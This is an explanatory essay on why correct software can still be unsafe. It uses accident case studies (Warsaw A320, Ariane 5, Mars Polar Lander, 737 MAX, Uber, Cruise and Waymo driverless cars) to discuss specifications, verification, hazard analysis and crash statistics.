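Besides its wheel brakes, an A320 has two devices for slowing down on the ground. Spoilers are panels on the wings that destroy lift and press the aircraft onto its wheels, and thrust reversers turn part of the engines' thrust forwards. Both are dangerous in the air, so the software keeps them locked until its sensors indicate that the aircraft has landed. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) sets out the conditions:

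- The spoilers extend if both main landing gear legs are compressed, each by a load of at least 6,300 kg, or if the wheels on both legs are turning faster than 72 knots.
- The reversers deploy only if both legs are compressed.

Other aircraft had reported sudden wind changes near the runway, and the tower reported wind from the right. The pilots therefore approached about 20 knots faster than usual, which Lufthansa's manual allowed, and banked slightly to the right. Both are ordinary precautions, but they made it harder to meet the software's conditions. At higher speed the wings carry more of the aircraft's weight, so the legs carry less, and a banked aircraft lands on one leg first.

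The right wheels touched the ground 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left leg registered the landing nine seconds and 755 metres later. In between, the pilots selected reverse thrust and pressed the brakes, but neither worked. The spoilers and reversers came on once the left leg was down, but the wheels were sliding on a film of water, and the wheel brakes took about four more seconds to act. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots. Going by the recorded speeds, it would have stopped at about the end of the runway if it had slowed from the first touch as well as it did later.

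The designers had protected against spoilers and reversers coming on in flight. They missed the opposite hazard, an aircraft on the runway that can't slow down. The pilots had no way to override the lock in an emergency.

The commission nevertheless named the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident and the aircraft's design only as a contributing factor. It had good reasons. The wind had changed direction, giving the aircraft a tailwind of about 18 knots at touchdown, above the limit of 10. The cockpit instruments showed the tailwind, and the pilots could still have broken off the landing. Leveson thinks there is a stronger argument for blaming the design of the automation in the A320's accidents. A safety engineer can accept both explanations, because designers have to expect unfavourable circumstances, including a pilot who misjudges the wind. The commission also asked Airbus to study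 an emergency override, though this would bring back some of the danger that the lock was meant to prevent.

A similar accident happened in Moscow in 2012. A Tupolev Tu-204 touched down so softly in a crosswind that the switches detecting weight on its wheels did not activate, and the reversers stayed locked. The pilots, believing the reversers were deploying as usual, increased engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the aircraft forwards, and it hit the embankment of a motorway.

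### Ariane 5, 1996: a disputed case

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about half a minute after lift-off. Nobody was hurt. Two identical units, one active and one in reserve, measured the rocket's movements and sent them to the main computer, which steered. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructs what went wrong:

1. A routine that aligned the units' sensors before launch kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, when it no longer had any use. The software came from Ariane 4, whose operators needed the routine to restart an interrupted countdown quickly. They had used it for that once, in 1989.
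2. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. A number that the routine calculated from this speed became too large for the 16 bits of memory reserved for it, which can hold nothing above 32,767.
3. The attempt to store the number caused an error, and the reserve unit shut down. The active unit did the same about a twentieth of a second later.
4. The active unit sent diagnostic data as it shut down. The main computer processed these data as flight measurements and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned sharply, and the air tore it apart.

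The engineers had missed the hazard that both units could shut down together because of their software. The specification required a unit to shut down after any error, which makes sense if errors come from random hardware faults and a healthy spare is ready to take over. But the spare ran the same program on the same data. This was a common-cause failure, like the rain that blinded both of the robot's sensors.

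Whether the software was correct is open to dispute. Most programmers would call a crash caused by an oversized number a bug. The engineers had looked for this kind of error, found seven variables that could cause it, and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, and because they reasoned that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This reasoning was wrong for the horizontal speed. The board blamed "specification and design errors in the software".

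However, the board also wrote that the supplier was only following the specification when it designed the units to shut down. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of that specification. On Ariane 4's trajectory, the number could never get too large, and the software had never failed in this way. The board considered the shutdown, rather than the oversized number, ultimately responsible for the loss of the rocket, because the units could have kept sending their best estimates.

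Comparing the code with its specification would not have led anyone to add the missing protection, because the specification did not mention how fast the new rocket would fly. Calling the missing protection a bug is still fair in everyday language, since a few more lines of code would have saved the rocket.

### Mars Polar Lander, 1999: a landing high above the ground

NASA lost contact with its Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, the day it was due to land near the south pole of Mars. The lander sent no data during its descent, so investigators could establish only the most probable cause of the loss.

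The lander descended on rocket engines, which had to stop as soon as it reached the ground or they might tip it over. A sensor on each leg detected the landing, but the sensors tended to give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, well above the surface. *SpaceNews' Testimony Before the House Science Committee* describes how the software could accept such a signal as a landing if it lasted for two readings. The software would have stored this result and shut down the engines as soon as it began to use the sensor data, at a height of 40 metres. The lander would then have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, or 50 miles an hour, according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's.

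Leveson adds that the software was not supposed to be reading the sensors when the legs unfolded. The programmers had started the readings early to spread the processor's work more evenly. If Leveson is right, the accident is partly an example of software doing more than its specification required.

The engineers knew about the false signals, but accounts differ on what they told the programmers. According to Dr. Dobb's, a requirement to ignore such events existed but did not describe them. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team, which reviewed NASA's Mars missions after the loss, found no software requirement to clear the false signals. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) adds that neither the software specification nor the test plans required anyone to verify that the lander was immune to them. These accounts are consistent if the system engineers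 wrote a general requirement but its meaning did not reach the programmers.

Two checks could still have caught the problem. The first was a test of the whole lander, but the engineers had wired the leg sensors incorrectly, so the false signals didn't show up. They did not repeat the test with the right wiring. The second came after NASA lost another Mars spacecraft in September 1999, when more than 50 senior experts drew up a fault tree for the landing. They listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure, but the manufacturer's incorrect description of the software and its testing led them to dismiss it.

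### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019: a rule that relied on one sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tend to push its nose up when the nose is already high. If the nose gets too high, the wings can stall, or lose their lift. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS. In manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS was meant to move the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high.

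On 29 October 2018 a sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave a reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS used only this sensor, although the aircraft had two, and pushed the nose down. The captain raised it with the switches on his control column, but a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another false reading activated MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

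The software did what Boeing had specified for such a high reading. Boeing had designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed, with a tail movement of at most 0.6 degrees. It later extended the system to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees for each activation.

Boeing considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It assumed that pilots would recognize the movement of the tail and correct it within seconds, and it tested this in a simulator. American investigators found that these tests had not included a false sensor reading. On the accident flights, the false reading also set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, so the pilots had to deal with several alarms at once. The Lion Air crew's manual did not mention MCAS. Boeing had missed the hazard of a system that kept pushing the nose down while the crew was still working out what was wrong.

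Unlike the other three accidents, this one began with a faulty input from one of the aircraft's sensors. A better sensor would have helped, but sensors on the outside of an aircraft do break, and a specification that gives one of them so much control over the tail is unsafe even if programmers implement it perfectly. Boeing's revised software compares both sensors, activates only once each time the nose gets too high, and never moves the tail so far that the pilots can't overcome it with the control column.

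### Does the specification usually cause the problem?

Four well-known accidents can show that correct software is sometimes dangerous, but not how often the specification is at fault. Leveson's best evidence on this is a study by the software researcher Robyn Lutz of 387 software errors that engineers found while assembling two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo, and testing each as a whole.

Lutz found that errors that could have endangered the spacecraft tended to arise differently from other errors. They came mostly from gaps between the documented requirements and what the spacecraft needed in order to work, or from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. Leveson reports that these dangerous errors did not involve mistakes in turning the documented requirements into code.

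This supports her argument, but the study covers only two spacecraft, and the errors came from a late stage of testing. Programmers normally find many coding mistakes earlier, when they test each piece of software separately, so the late tests should turn up fewer of them. This is partly an advantage for studying safety, because errors that survive the early tests are the most likely to reach a finished product. But testers found these 387 errors before launch, so they show what kind of dangerous mistake is hard to find early and don't establish what causes most accidents.

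Leveson's conclusion that making software more correct will have "little impact on safety" is too strong. Between 1985 and 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients, partly because of programming errors. One error involved a counter that returned to zero after every 256 steps, which made the software skip a safety check. Removing such errors saves lives, though it may have less effect in industries like aviation, where programmers already remove most of them and flawed specifications account for most of the remaining problem.

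### Is a wrong specification just another bug?

A sceptic could reply that this is a dispute about words. If a specification tells a robot to stop in front of a bus, the specification has a bug, and engineers should find and fix it like any other bug.

If "bug" means only a departure from the specification, a program with no known bugs can still be unsafe, even if it has passed its tests. Testers normally get the expected result from the specification. If the specification is wrong, the expected result is wrong too, and repeating the test makes the tester more confident without revealing the error.

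The supplier of Ariane 5's measuring units tested them rigorously, and for some conditions beyond what the rocket would need. Nobody tested them on Ariane 5's trajectory, mainly because the specification left it out, and the same omission affected the code.

Other kinds of tests can reveal a wrong specification. The inquiry board found that feeding the units simulated signals from an Ariane 5 flight would have exposed the problem, and simulations after the accident reproduced it exactly. The project had planned to include the real units in its simulations of the whole flight but dropped the idea in 1992, partly because the units had already passed their own tests and the simulator could not match their precision. The board accepted the technical arguments but thought the engineers should have used a less precise simulation to test the whole system.

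Tests of whole systems also revealed the errors Lutz studied, and researchers found a flaw in the requirement for a two-inch block by lowering garage doors onto a mannequin. In each case, somebody compared the system's behaviour with what people needed from it, not only with written requirements. Engineers call this *validation*, while checking a system against its specification is *verification*. The sceptic is right that testing can find bad specifications. However, validation works only if the testers recreate the dangerous situation and recognize it as dangerous, which requires some form of hazard analysis, such as STPA.

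A programmer can fix a faulty line of code by reading the specification, but according to Leveson, the most serious software problems arise earlier, when an expert on autopilots, for example, has to explain to a software engineer what an autopilot should do. Better communication helps if the expert knows the answer, but not if nobody has worked out what the software should do when one wheel is on the ground and the other is in the air.

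### What a proof of correctness proves

Testing covers only some of the possible inputs, so some engineers use *formal verification* instead. They write the specification in mathematical language and prove that the program satisfies it for every input the specification allows. Dijkstra objected that tests can't show the absence of bugs, but such a proof can, at least for bugs that violate the specification.

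But to conclude that a system will avoid a hazard, engineers need three things to be true:

1. The program P satisfies the specification S.
2. If S holds, and the surroundings behave as described in a set of assumptions A, the hazard H cannot occur.
3. The assumptions A are true of the real world.

A proof of correctness establishes only that P satisfies S. For the delivery robot, S might include this rule:

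> Whenever the connection has been down for more than two seconds, the speed command to the wheels is zero.

A programmer could prove that the software obeys this rule in every possible state. The proof would be valid, but the robot would still stop in the middle of the road whenever a lorry blocked its connection. For this hazard the second statement is false, because traffic lights change while the robot is standing there. Similarly, a proof that the A320's reversers never deploy unless both legs are compressed would have been valid throughout the landing at Warsaw.

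Engineers can also try to prove the second statement by describing the road, the traffic and the network mathematically and showing that a robot following S never stands in the path of a vehicle. The attempt could well have exposed the two-second rule, because the proof would have failed. But such a proof covers only hazards that somebody has identified, and its result depends on its assumptions. If the description of the road leaves out buses that run through the end of a red light, the proof can succeed and a bus can still hit the robot. No proof can establish that the description is complete, because the real road is not a mathematical object.

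To prove that Ariane's number for horizontal speed always fits into 16 bits, an engineer has to assume a maximum speed. A proof that assumed Ariane 4's trajectory would have succeeded, but it would not have applied to Ariane 5. It would still have been useful, because the engineer would have had to write down the maximum, and anyone who reused the software could have compared it with the new trajectory. The inquiry board complained that the units' specification did not state such limits, and wanted such statements to be mandatory for all critical equipment.

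### When unreliable equipment is safe

A system can also be unreliable but safe. A garage door whose electric eye reacts to every falling leaf will often stay open when its owner wants it closed, but it won't crush anyone. Engineers deliberately make this trade-off when they design *fail-safe* equipment, which goes into a harmless state when something breaks. The railway signals that turn red when their two programs disagree are an example.

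People can also be unreliable yet safe. An operator who ignores a procedure is unreliable by definition, but Leveson points to many cases in which operators prevented an accident by ignoring a procedure that didn't fit the situation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, by contrast, the operators followed their training, and doing so contributed to the accident.

Engineers sometimes have to trade safety against reliability. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but at a higher pressure, so the explosion can do more damage. The best ways to protect a nuclear bomb from accidental detonation also make it less likely to detonate when someone orders it to.

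Leveson concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". This is right about systems in general, but a particular system may well need to be reliable to be safe. A lift can stop between floors and keep its passengers safe, but an aircraft over the ocean can't stop, so its engines have to keep running. Leveson acknowledges that engineers may have to prevent failures to keep a system safe. How far they can trade reliability for safety depends on whether the machine has a harmless state it can enter.

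### How the idea entered car standards

ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a damaged circuit that makes a car brake hard for no reason. But a car can also brake hard because its radar picks up a metal sign above the road and the software, working as designed, classifies it as an obstacle. A lorry behind is just as likely to hit the car in either case.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with such cases. It concerns the *safety of the intended functionality*, usually shortened to SOTIF, and its central term is the *functional insufficiency*. Koopman and Widen explain that this can take two forms:

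- An *insufficiency of specification* is a gap in the requirements. The robot's two-second rule is an example, because it makes no distinction between a pavement and a road.
- A *performance insufficiency* is a limit of the technology. The robot in Tallinn that entered a crossing on red had a camera system that could not reliably tell the signal from other lights at night.

An insufficiency may be harmless for years until a *triggering condition* turns it into hazardous behaviour. For the two-second rule, the trigger is a lorry that blocks the connection during a crossing. In Tallinn, the trigger included an illuminated advertisement. These terms also fit the older accidents. At Warsaw, the insufficiency was the requirement for both legs to be compressed, and the trigger was a fast landing on one leg on a wet runway.

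The standard also widens the definition of a hazard from malfunctioning behaviour to any hazardous behaviour of the vehicle, whatever the cause. This brings the car industry much closer to Leveson's view. The standard includes misuse that the carmaker could reasonably foresee, so the carmaker can't simply blame a driver who misunderstands what the car can do.

To apply the standard, engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them. They address the known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or limiting where the car may drive. They then search for unknown hazardous scenarios through analysis, simulation and driving, until they judge that the remaining risk is no longer unreasonable. Koopman and Widen point out that this process assumes engineers can write a sufficiently complete specification before they release the car. The standard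 accounts for the need to learn by experiment, but engineers cannot tell directly from the number of scenarios they have found how many are left.

A company can make the task smaller by restricting the operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is designed to work. If it allowed its cars to drive only in one city, by day and in dry weather, it would have far fewer scenarios to consider. Ariane 4's software also had a domain in which it was safe, but nobody wrote that domain down, and the engineers used the software outside it.

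Somebody still has to make sure the machine stays within its domain. A pilot can decide not to take off in a storm, but a driverless car has no driver to make that kind of decision. Koopman and Widen therefore argue that enforcing the limits has to be part of what "safe" means. The car has to recognize when it should not start a trip, and it needs a safe response if fog comes down while it is on a motorway. The simplest response is to stop at once, which is the same rule that left the delivery robot standing in the road.

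## What has test-driving shown about driverless cars?

Companies that develop driverless cars usually test them on public roads with a trained operator behind the wheel. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US transport accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how Uber did this. In early 2018 Uber's self-driving unit had 40 test cars and 254 operators in Tempe, Arizona. The cars drove themselves round fixed routes, and the operator had to take over in an emergency. The operator could also use a tablet to mark unusual events, such as a stopped school bus or an odd manoeuvre by the software. Engineers used the recordings to improve the software for further test drives.

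By March 2018, Uber's test fleet had driven one 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles, without killing anyone. By the rule of three, this shows with 95% confidence only that the fleet's death rate was below one per 187,000 miles. That limit is almost 500 times the death rate for human drivers. Uber had also recorded 37 crashes and incidents at its test sites since September 2016. In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit the Uber car, usually from behind, so this record was not much help in identifying risks other than rear-end crashes.

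### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian away from the crosswalk

At 9:58 in the evening on 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, about 115 metres from the nearest crosswalk. An Uber test car on its second lap of the loop hit and killed her. The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | What the software registered | What the car did |
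|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | Continued |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | By turns a vehicle and an unknown object, either standing still or driving along the next lane | Continued |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, standing still, then riding along the next lane | Continued |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer round it |
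| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Held back its brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | The same | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | – | The operator took the wheel, at 39 mph |

The car was about 107 metres away when its radar first detected the woman. The car could have stopped in about 41 metres, even within the software's limits on braking. The sensors worked, but the software could not predict where she was going. It put each object into a class, such as vehicle or bicycle, and predicted the object's path from its class and earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. It never classed her as a pedestrian, because its design made no allowance for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

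The one-second delay was also part of the design. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they programmed it to wait while it checked the danger or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the wait began. After that second, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not merely to make it less severe.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, Uber's weak supervision of its operators, Arizona's lax oversight, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement. According to Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture*, NTSB chairman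 Robert Sumwalt called the errors of the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", an ineffective safety culture.

A hazard analysis could easily have identified the hazard of a car on course to hit someone crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber already trained its operators to watch for such pedestrians, using motorized dummies on a closed course, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. But nobody had turned this knowledge into a requirement for the software. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

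An analyst using STPA would have asked when it is dangerous for the computer not to brake, which leads to the one-second delay. The analyst would then have asked what protects a pedestrian during that second. The only protection was a single operator relying on training and procedures, the weakest kind of mitigation. Uber had removed the second operator from each car the previous autumn. It had also arranged for Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

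After the crash, Uber's engineers changed the software to keep a record of an object's earlier positions and allow for people crossing the road anywhere. They also removed the delay and kept Volvo's braking switched on. In Uber's simulation of the accident, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. Uber's operators had already been encountering the hazard before she died.

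### San Francisco, 2023: pulling over with someone underneath

Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, ran driverless taxis without an operator on board. On 2 October 2023 one of them was involved in an accident in San Francisco:

1. A car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of the Cruise taxi.
2. The taxi braked, but hit her and stopped with her underneath.
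3. Its software wrongly registered a collision from the side and began to pull over, so as not to block the road.
4. The taxi dragged her about 20 feet, at up to about 7 mph, before it stopped again.

The dragging probably injured her further, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund.

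The hazard is that the car moves while a person is underneath it. An analyst might not have thought of the first collision, which was unusual, but didn't need to, because people can end up under a car in many ways, such as by falling off a bicycle. An analyst who asked when the command to pull over could be unsafe would have had a good chance of listing this hazard. The delivery robot's designers assumed that stopping was always safe, and Cruise's designers assumed much the same about clearing the road.

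Even if Cruise had identified the hazard, a car's sensors might not have been able to detect what was under the car. But the company could have required its cars to stay where they were after any collision that might involve a person, until a human had checked. Cruise recalled its fleet the following month to change how the cars behaved after a collision.

Cruise also failed to report the crash fully to the federal regulator. Making cars safer by driving them, logging their failures and fixing the causes depends on the company keeping an honest log, and a company under commercial pressure has reasons to leave out the worst entries.

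### How good is Waymo's crash record?

The strongest evidence in favour of driverless cars comes from Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and provides more than half a million driverless taxi rides a week. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Teoh and colleagues used a different method and found 68% fewer crashes:

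| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Miles without a driver | 271.3 million | 50 million |
| Crashes counted | Any reported injury | Serious enough that a reasonable person would call the police |
| Waymo's crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human drivers' crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Difference | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |

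The human baseline is the difficult part of such a comparison. Companies have to report even very minor crashes of driverless cars, while human drivers often don't report theirs. Waymo builds its baseline from police records and official mileage figures for the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because an estimated 32% of crashes with injuries are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the 82% would shrink to about 74%.

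Teoh and colleagues instead counted only the Waymo crashes that they thought a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They read the reports on 736 crashes of driverless and test cars from several companies and judged that 22% met this standard. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver. They admit that these judgments were subjective, but they counted doubtful cases against the cars. The study is independent of Waymo except for the mileage, which only Waymo has. No other company publishes enough mileage for such a comparison, so the result cannot be extended to Waymo's competitors.

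How much safer Waymo's cars look in San Francisco depends heavily on the baseline for human drivers. Waymo puts that baseline at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27, but they include Oakland and other surrounding areas and count only crashes that the police recorded. Waymo's own rate in the city is 0.67. Comparing this with the lower baseline is unfair to Waymo, because its rate covers all reported injuries, not just those in police records. Even so, Waymo's rate is about half the human one.

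Many Waymo cars drive around empty, which could also lower the number of injuries because there are fewer people to hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside. But crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82%, and whether an airbag goes off does not depend on how many people are in the car.

Waymo's cars have had about three serious-injury crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. Three is a small number, but the difference is too large to be plausibly explained by chance. On the city streets where it operates, Waymo's fleet has almost certainly injured fewer people than average human drivers would have.

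Waymo's mileage is now close to the 275 million miles that driverless cars would need to drive without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. But this doesn't settle the question, because Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes and says that it has not yet driven enough to detect a significant difference in them. Its total also combines many versions of the software and hardware. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the study included only crashes that humans had caused, so it could not reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

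Waymo's cars drove more than 80% of the 271.3 million miles after 2024, when the company was already selling rides to the public, so it did not have this evidence when it released them. Its good record therefore doesn't show that a company can establish safety by test-driving before release. Waymo says that its crash data were never meant for deciding whether the cars are safe enough, and that it decides this before each release with a safety case that includes an analysis of possible hazards.

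### Closed lanes and school buses

Both studies exclude freeways. Waymo began to offer freeway rides to the public in November 2025, and within a few months its cars were driving into closed lanes:

- On 18 May 2026 seven cars drove between the cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo stopped its freeway rides and in June recalled all 3,871 of its cars, which in practice meant changing their software.
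- In July the cars began to return to the freeways.
- On 5 November three cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame.
- On 6 November a car on another freeway tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.
- On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped its freeway rides in other states too.
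- On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars.

The California department called Waymo's freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars repeatedly entered areas where people were working, as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. The cars entered closed lanes eleven times between 1 October and 9 November, without causing a collision or an injury, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. At the end of November, Waymo's only remedy was to stay off the freeways.

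The second recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's signals until something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

A third problem, illegally passing school buses, had been going on for more than a year. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars often stopped and then drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo changed the software that November and recalled about 3,000 cars in December. But *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that, according to school officials in Austin, Texas,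 the violations continued. On 9 November 2026 the federal car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

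One of the later violations had a different cause, so the original fix could not have prevented it. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a question to a human helper in Michigan about whether the bus's signals were active. The helper wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). An analyst who included the remote helper in the control structure would have asked what happens if the helper gives a wrong answer.

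Waymo attributed the first school-bus violations to programming meant to keep its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. According to recall documents quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, a waiting car could classify itself as blocking the school bus and drive on "to cease impeding the other vehicle". Waymo gave a similar explanation for the June recall. In a filing quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), it said that the cars either failed to recognize the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding "other freeway hazards".

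Uber's one-second delay and Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre each protected people from one hazard, needless hard braking in Uber's case and a car blocking the road in Cruise's, but created another. Road tests reveal such a conflict only if both hazards happen to arise together. Analysts can look for it on paper by asking when following each protective rule would be dangerous.

### Does the crash rate answer the question?

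Waymo's defenders think the crash record matters far more than the events of November. After the IIHS study appeared, Jonathan Adkins, the head of an association of state highway safety officials, said that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video", as Smart Cities Dive reported. Waymo's crash rate per million miles is also falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' own analysis of federal data in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

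Human drivers break the same rules. Five other vehicles passed the school bus in Austin that January morning. A regulator that banned the whole fleet over incidents in which nobody was hurt could easily cause more injuries than it prevented if passengers switched to human drivers who crash more often.

Critics reply that Waymo knew about these hazards and left them unresolved. A crash rate measures losses, not hazards such as driving into a closed lane. Eleven entries into closed lanes without a collision are weak evidence that the next one will be harmless. If each entry had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be a 5% chance that none of the eleven did. At freeway speed, a single collision with a road crew could kill several people.

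Because all the cars run similar software, they can also make the same mistake one after another, as seven of them did on 18 May. A shared mistake like this hardly affects an average over millions of ordinary miles, but it could cause a series of accidents at one badly marked construction site.

The critics are right about freeways. The impressive crash rates come from city streets and are weak evidence about a freeway service that started in late 2025, and a hazard that returned within four months of the repair was clearly not under control. Koopman called the November incidents concerning and welcomed the ban as firmer action than regulators had taken before, according to WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). The defenders have the better argument about city streets, and California's decision to let Waymo keep driving there was reasonable.

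The school bus violations are a harder case because they happened on city streets, where the overall record is excellent. No car is known to have hit a child during one of them. But a fleet with a very low average injury rate can still expose children at bus stops to unnecessary risk. A low average does not justify leaving that risk in place when a software change could remove it.

Teoh and colleagues warn that crashing less often than human drivers does not make a driverless car "safe". The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car can beat it and still crash in situations that a careful driver would handle well. Waymo sometimes uses a stricter comparison, with a fully attentive human driver. On 23 January 2026 one of its cars hit a child who had run into the road from behind a parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo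 says that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that in its model a fully attentive driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. But a careful driver might have been going more slowly to begin with, and federal investigators are asking how the car should behave near a school when children are arriving.

### The case for releasing cars early

RAND, whose researchers calculated the 275 million miles, later published a study arguing for releasing driverless cars before they are nearly perfect. According to Waymo's summary, the study found that releasing cars that crash only slightly less often than humans would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

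An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in some region, and driverless cars could take over half of the driving. If the cars are 10% safer, they save five lives a year. Waiting ten years for a better car would mean 50 more deaths, unless early release slowed the improvements.

However, the argument works only if somebody knows the cars are 10% safer. If they are 10% more dangerous, the same decision causes 50 deaths instead of preventing them. Test-driving can't distinguish between these two cases without billions of miles, so releasing a slightly safer car is harder to justify than releasing a much safer one. Waymo's advantage on city streets is large enough to show up quickly in the injury figures, but only once many of the cars are on the road.

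Releasing an unsafe car can also delay safer ones. Teoh and colleagues write that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down those companies' programmes. A company that wants the benefits of early release therefore has a practical reason to deal with the obvious hazards first. It can also release a service in stages. Waymo could have kept its city service and held back freeway rides until its cars could reliably recognize a closed lane.

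### Looking for surprises

Koopman argues that a team should test on public roads to find out whether it has overlooked any hazards, after it has dealt with the ones it has identified. It can look for bugs in a simulator or on a closed track, where a mistake doesn't endanger the public. If a road test reveals a known type of failure, the car was not ready for the road. If it reveals a new type, the team should repair the software and also ask why its analysis missed the problem and what else it may have missed.

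A team looking for bugs can treat a month with fewer failures as progress, but a team looking for problems it did not anticipate needs to track how often new *kinds* of problem appear. If new kinds keep appearing, the list of hazards is still incomplete, even if each problem is rare and quickly fixed.

By this standard, the pedestrian in Tempe was no surprise, because people cross roads everywhere. The closed freeway lanes should not have been a surprise either, and by November 2026 Waymo had known about the problem for months. Anyone listing the hazards for a car would probably include floods, yet in the same year Waymo paused its service in parts of Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

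The collision involving the police officer is closer to a real surprise. Engineers who plan for hand signals will think first of an officer the car fails to notice or misunderstands. They may not consider an officer the car understands perfectly but then loses sight of behind a passing lorry. A careful analyst could have found this case by asking how the car's information might go out of date. But people tend to notice such details only on a real street, and road tests with an attentive operator on board are a sensible way to look for them.

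## How well does hazard analysis itself work?

To test whether analysts foresee accidents, researchers could compare the hazards that a team listed before a system went into use with everything that went wrong afterwards. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) describes such studies as one way to judge a method, but notes that researchers often compare methods with each other instead. If two teams analyse the same system and write very different lists, at least one list must be incomplete, even if nobody knows the full set of hazards. If the lists agree, both teams may still have missed the same hazards.

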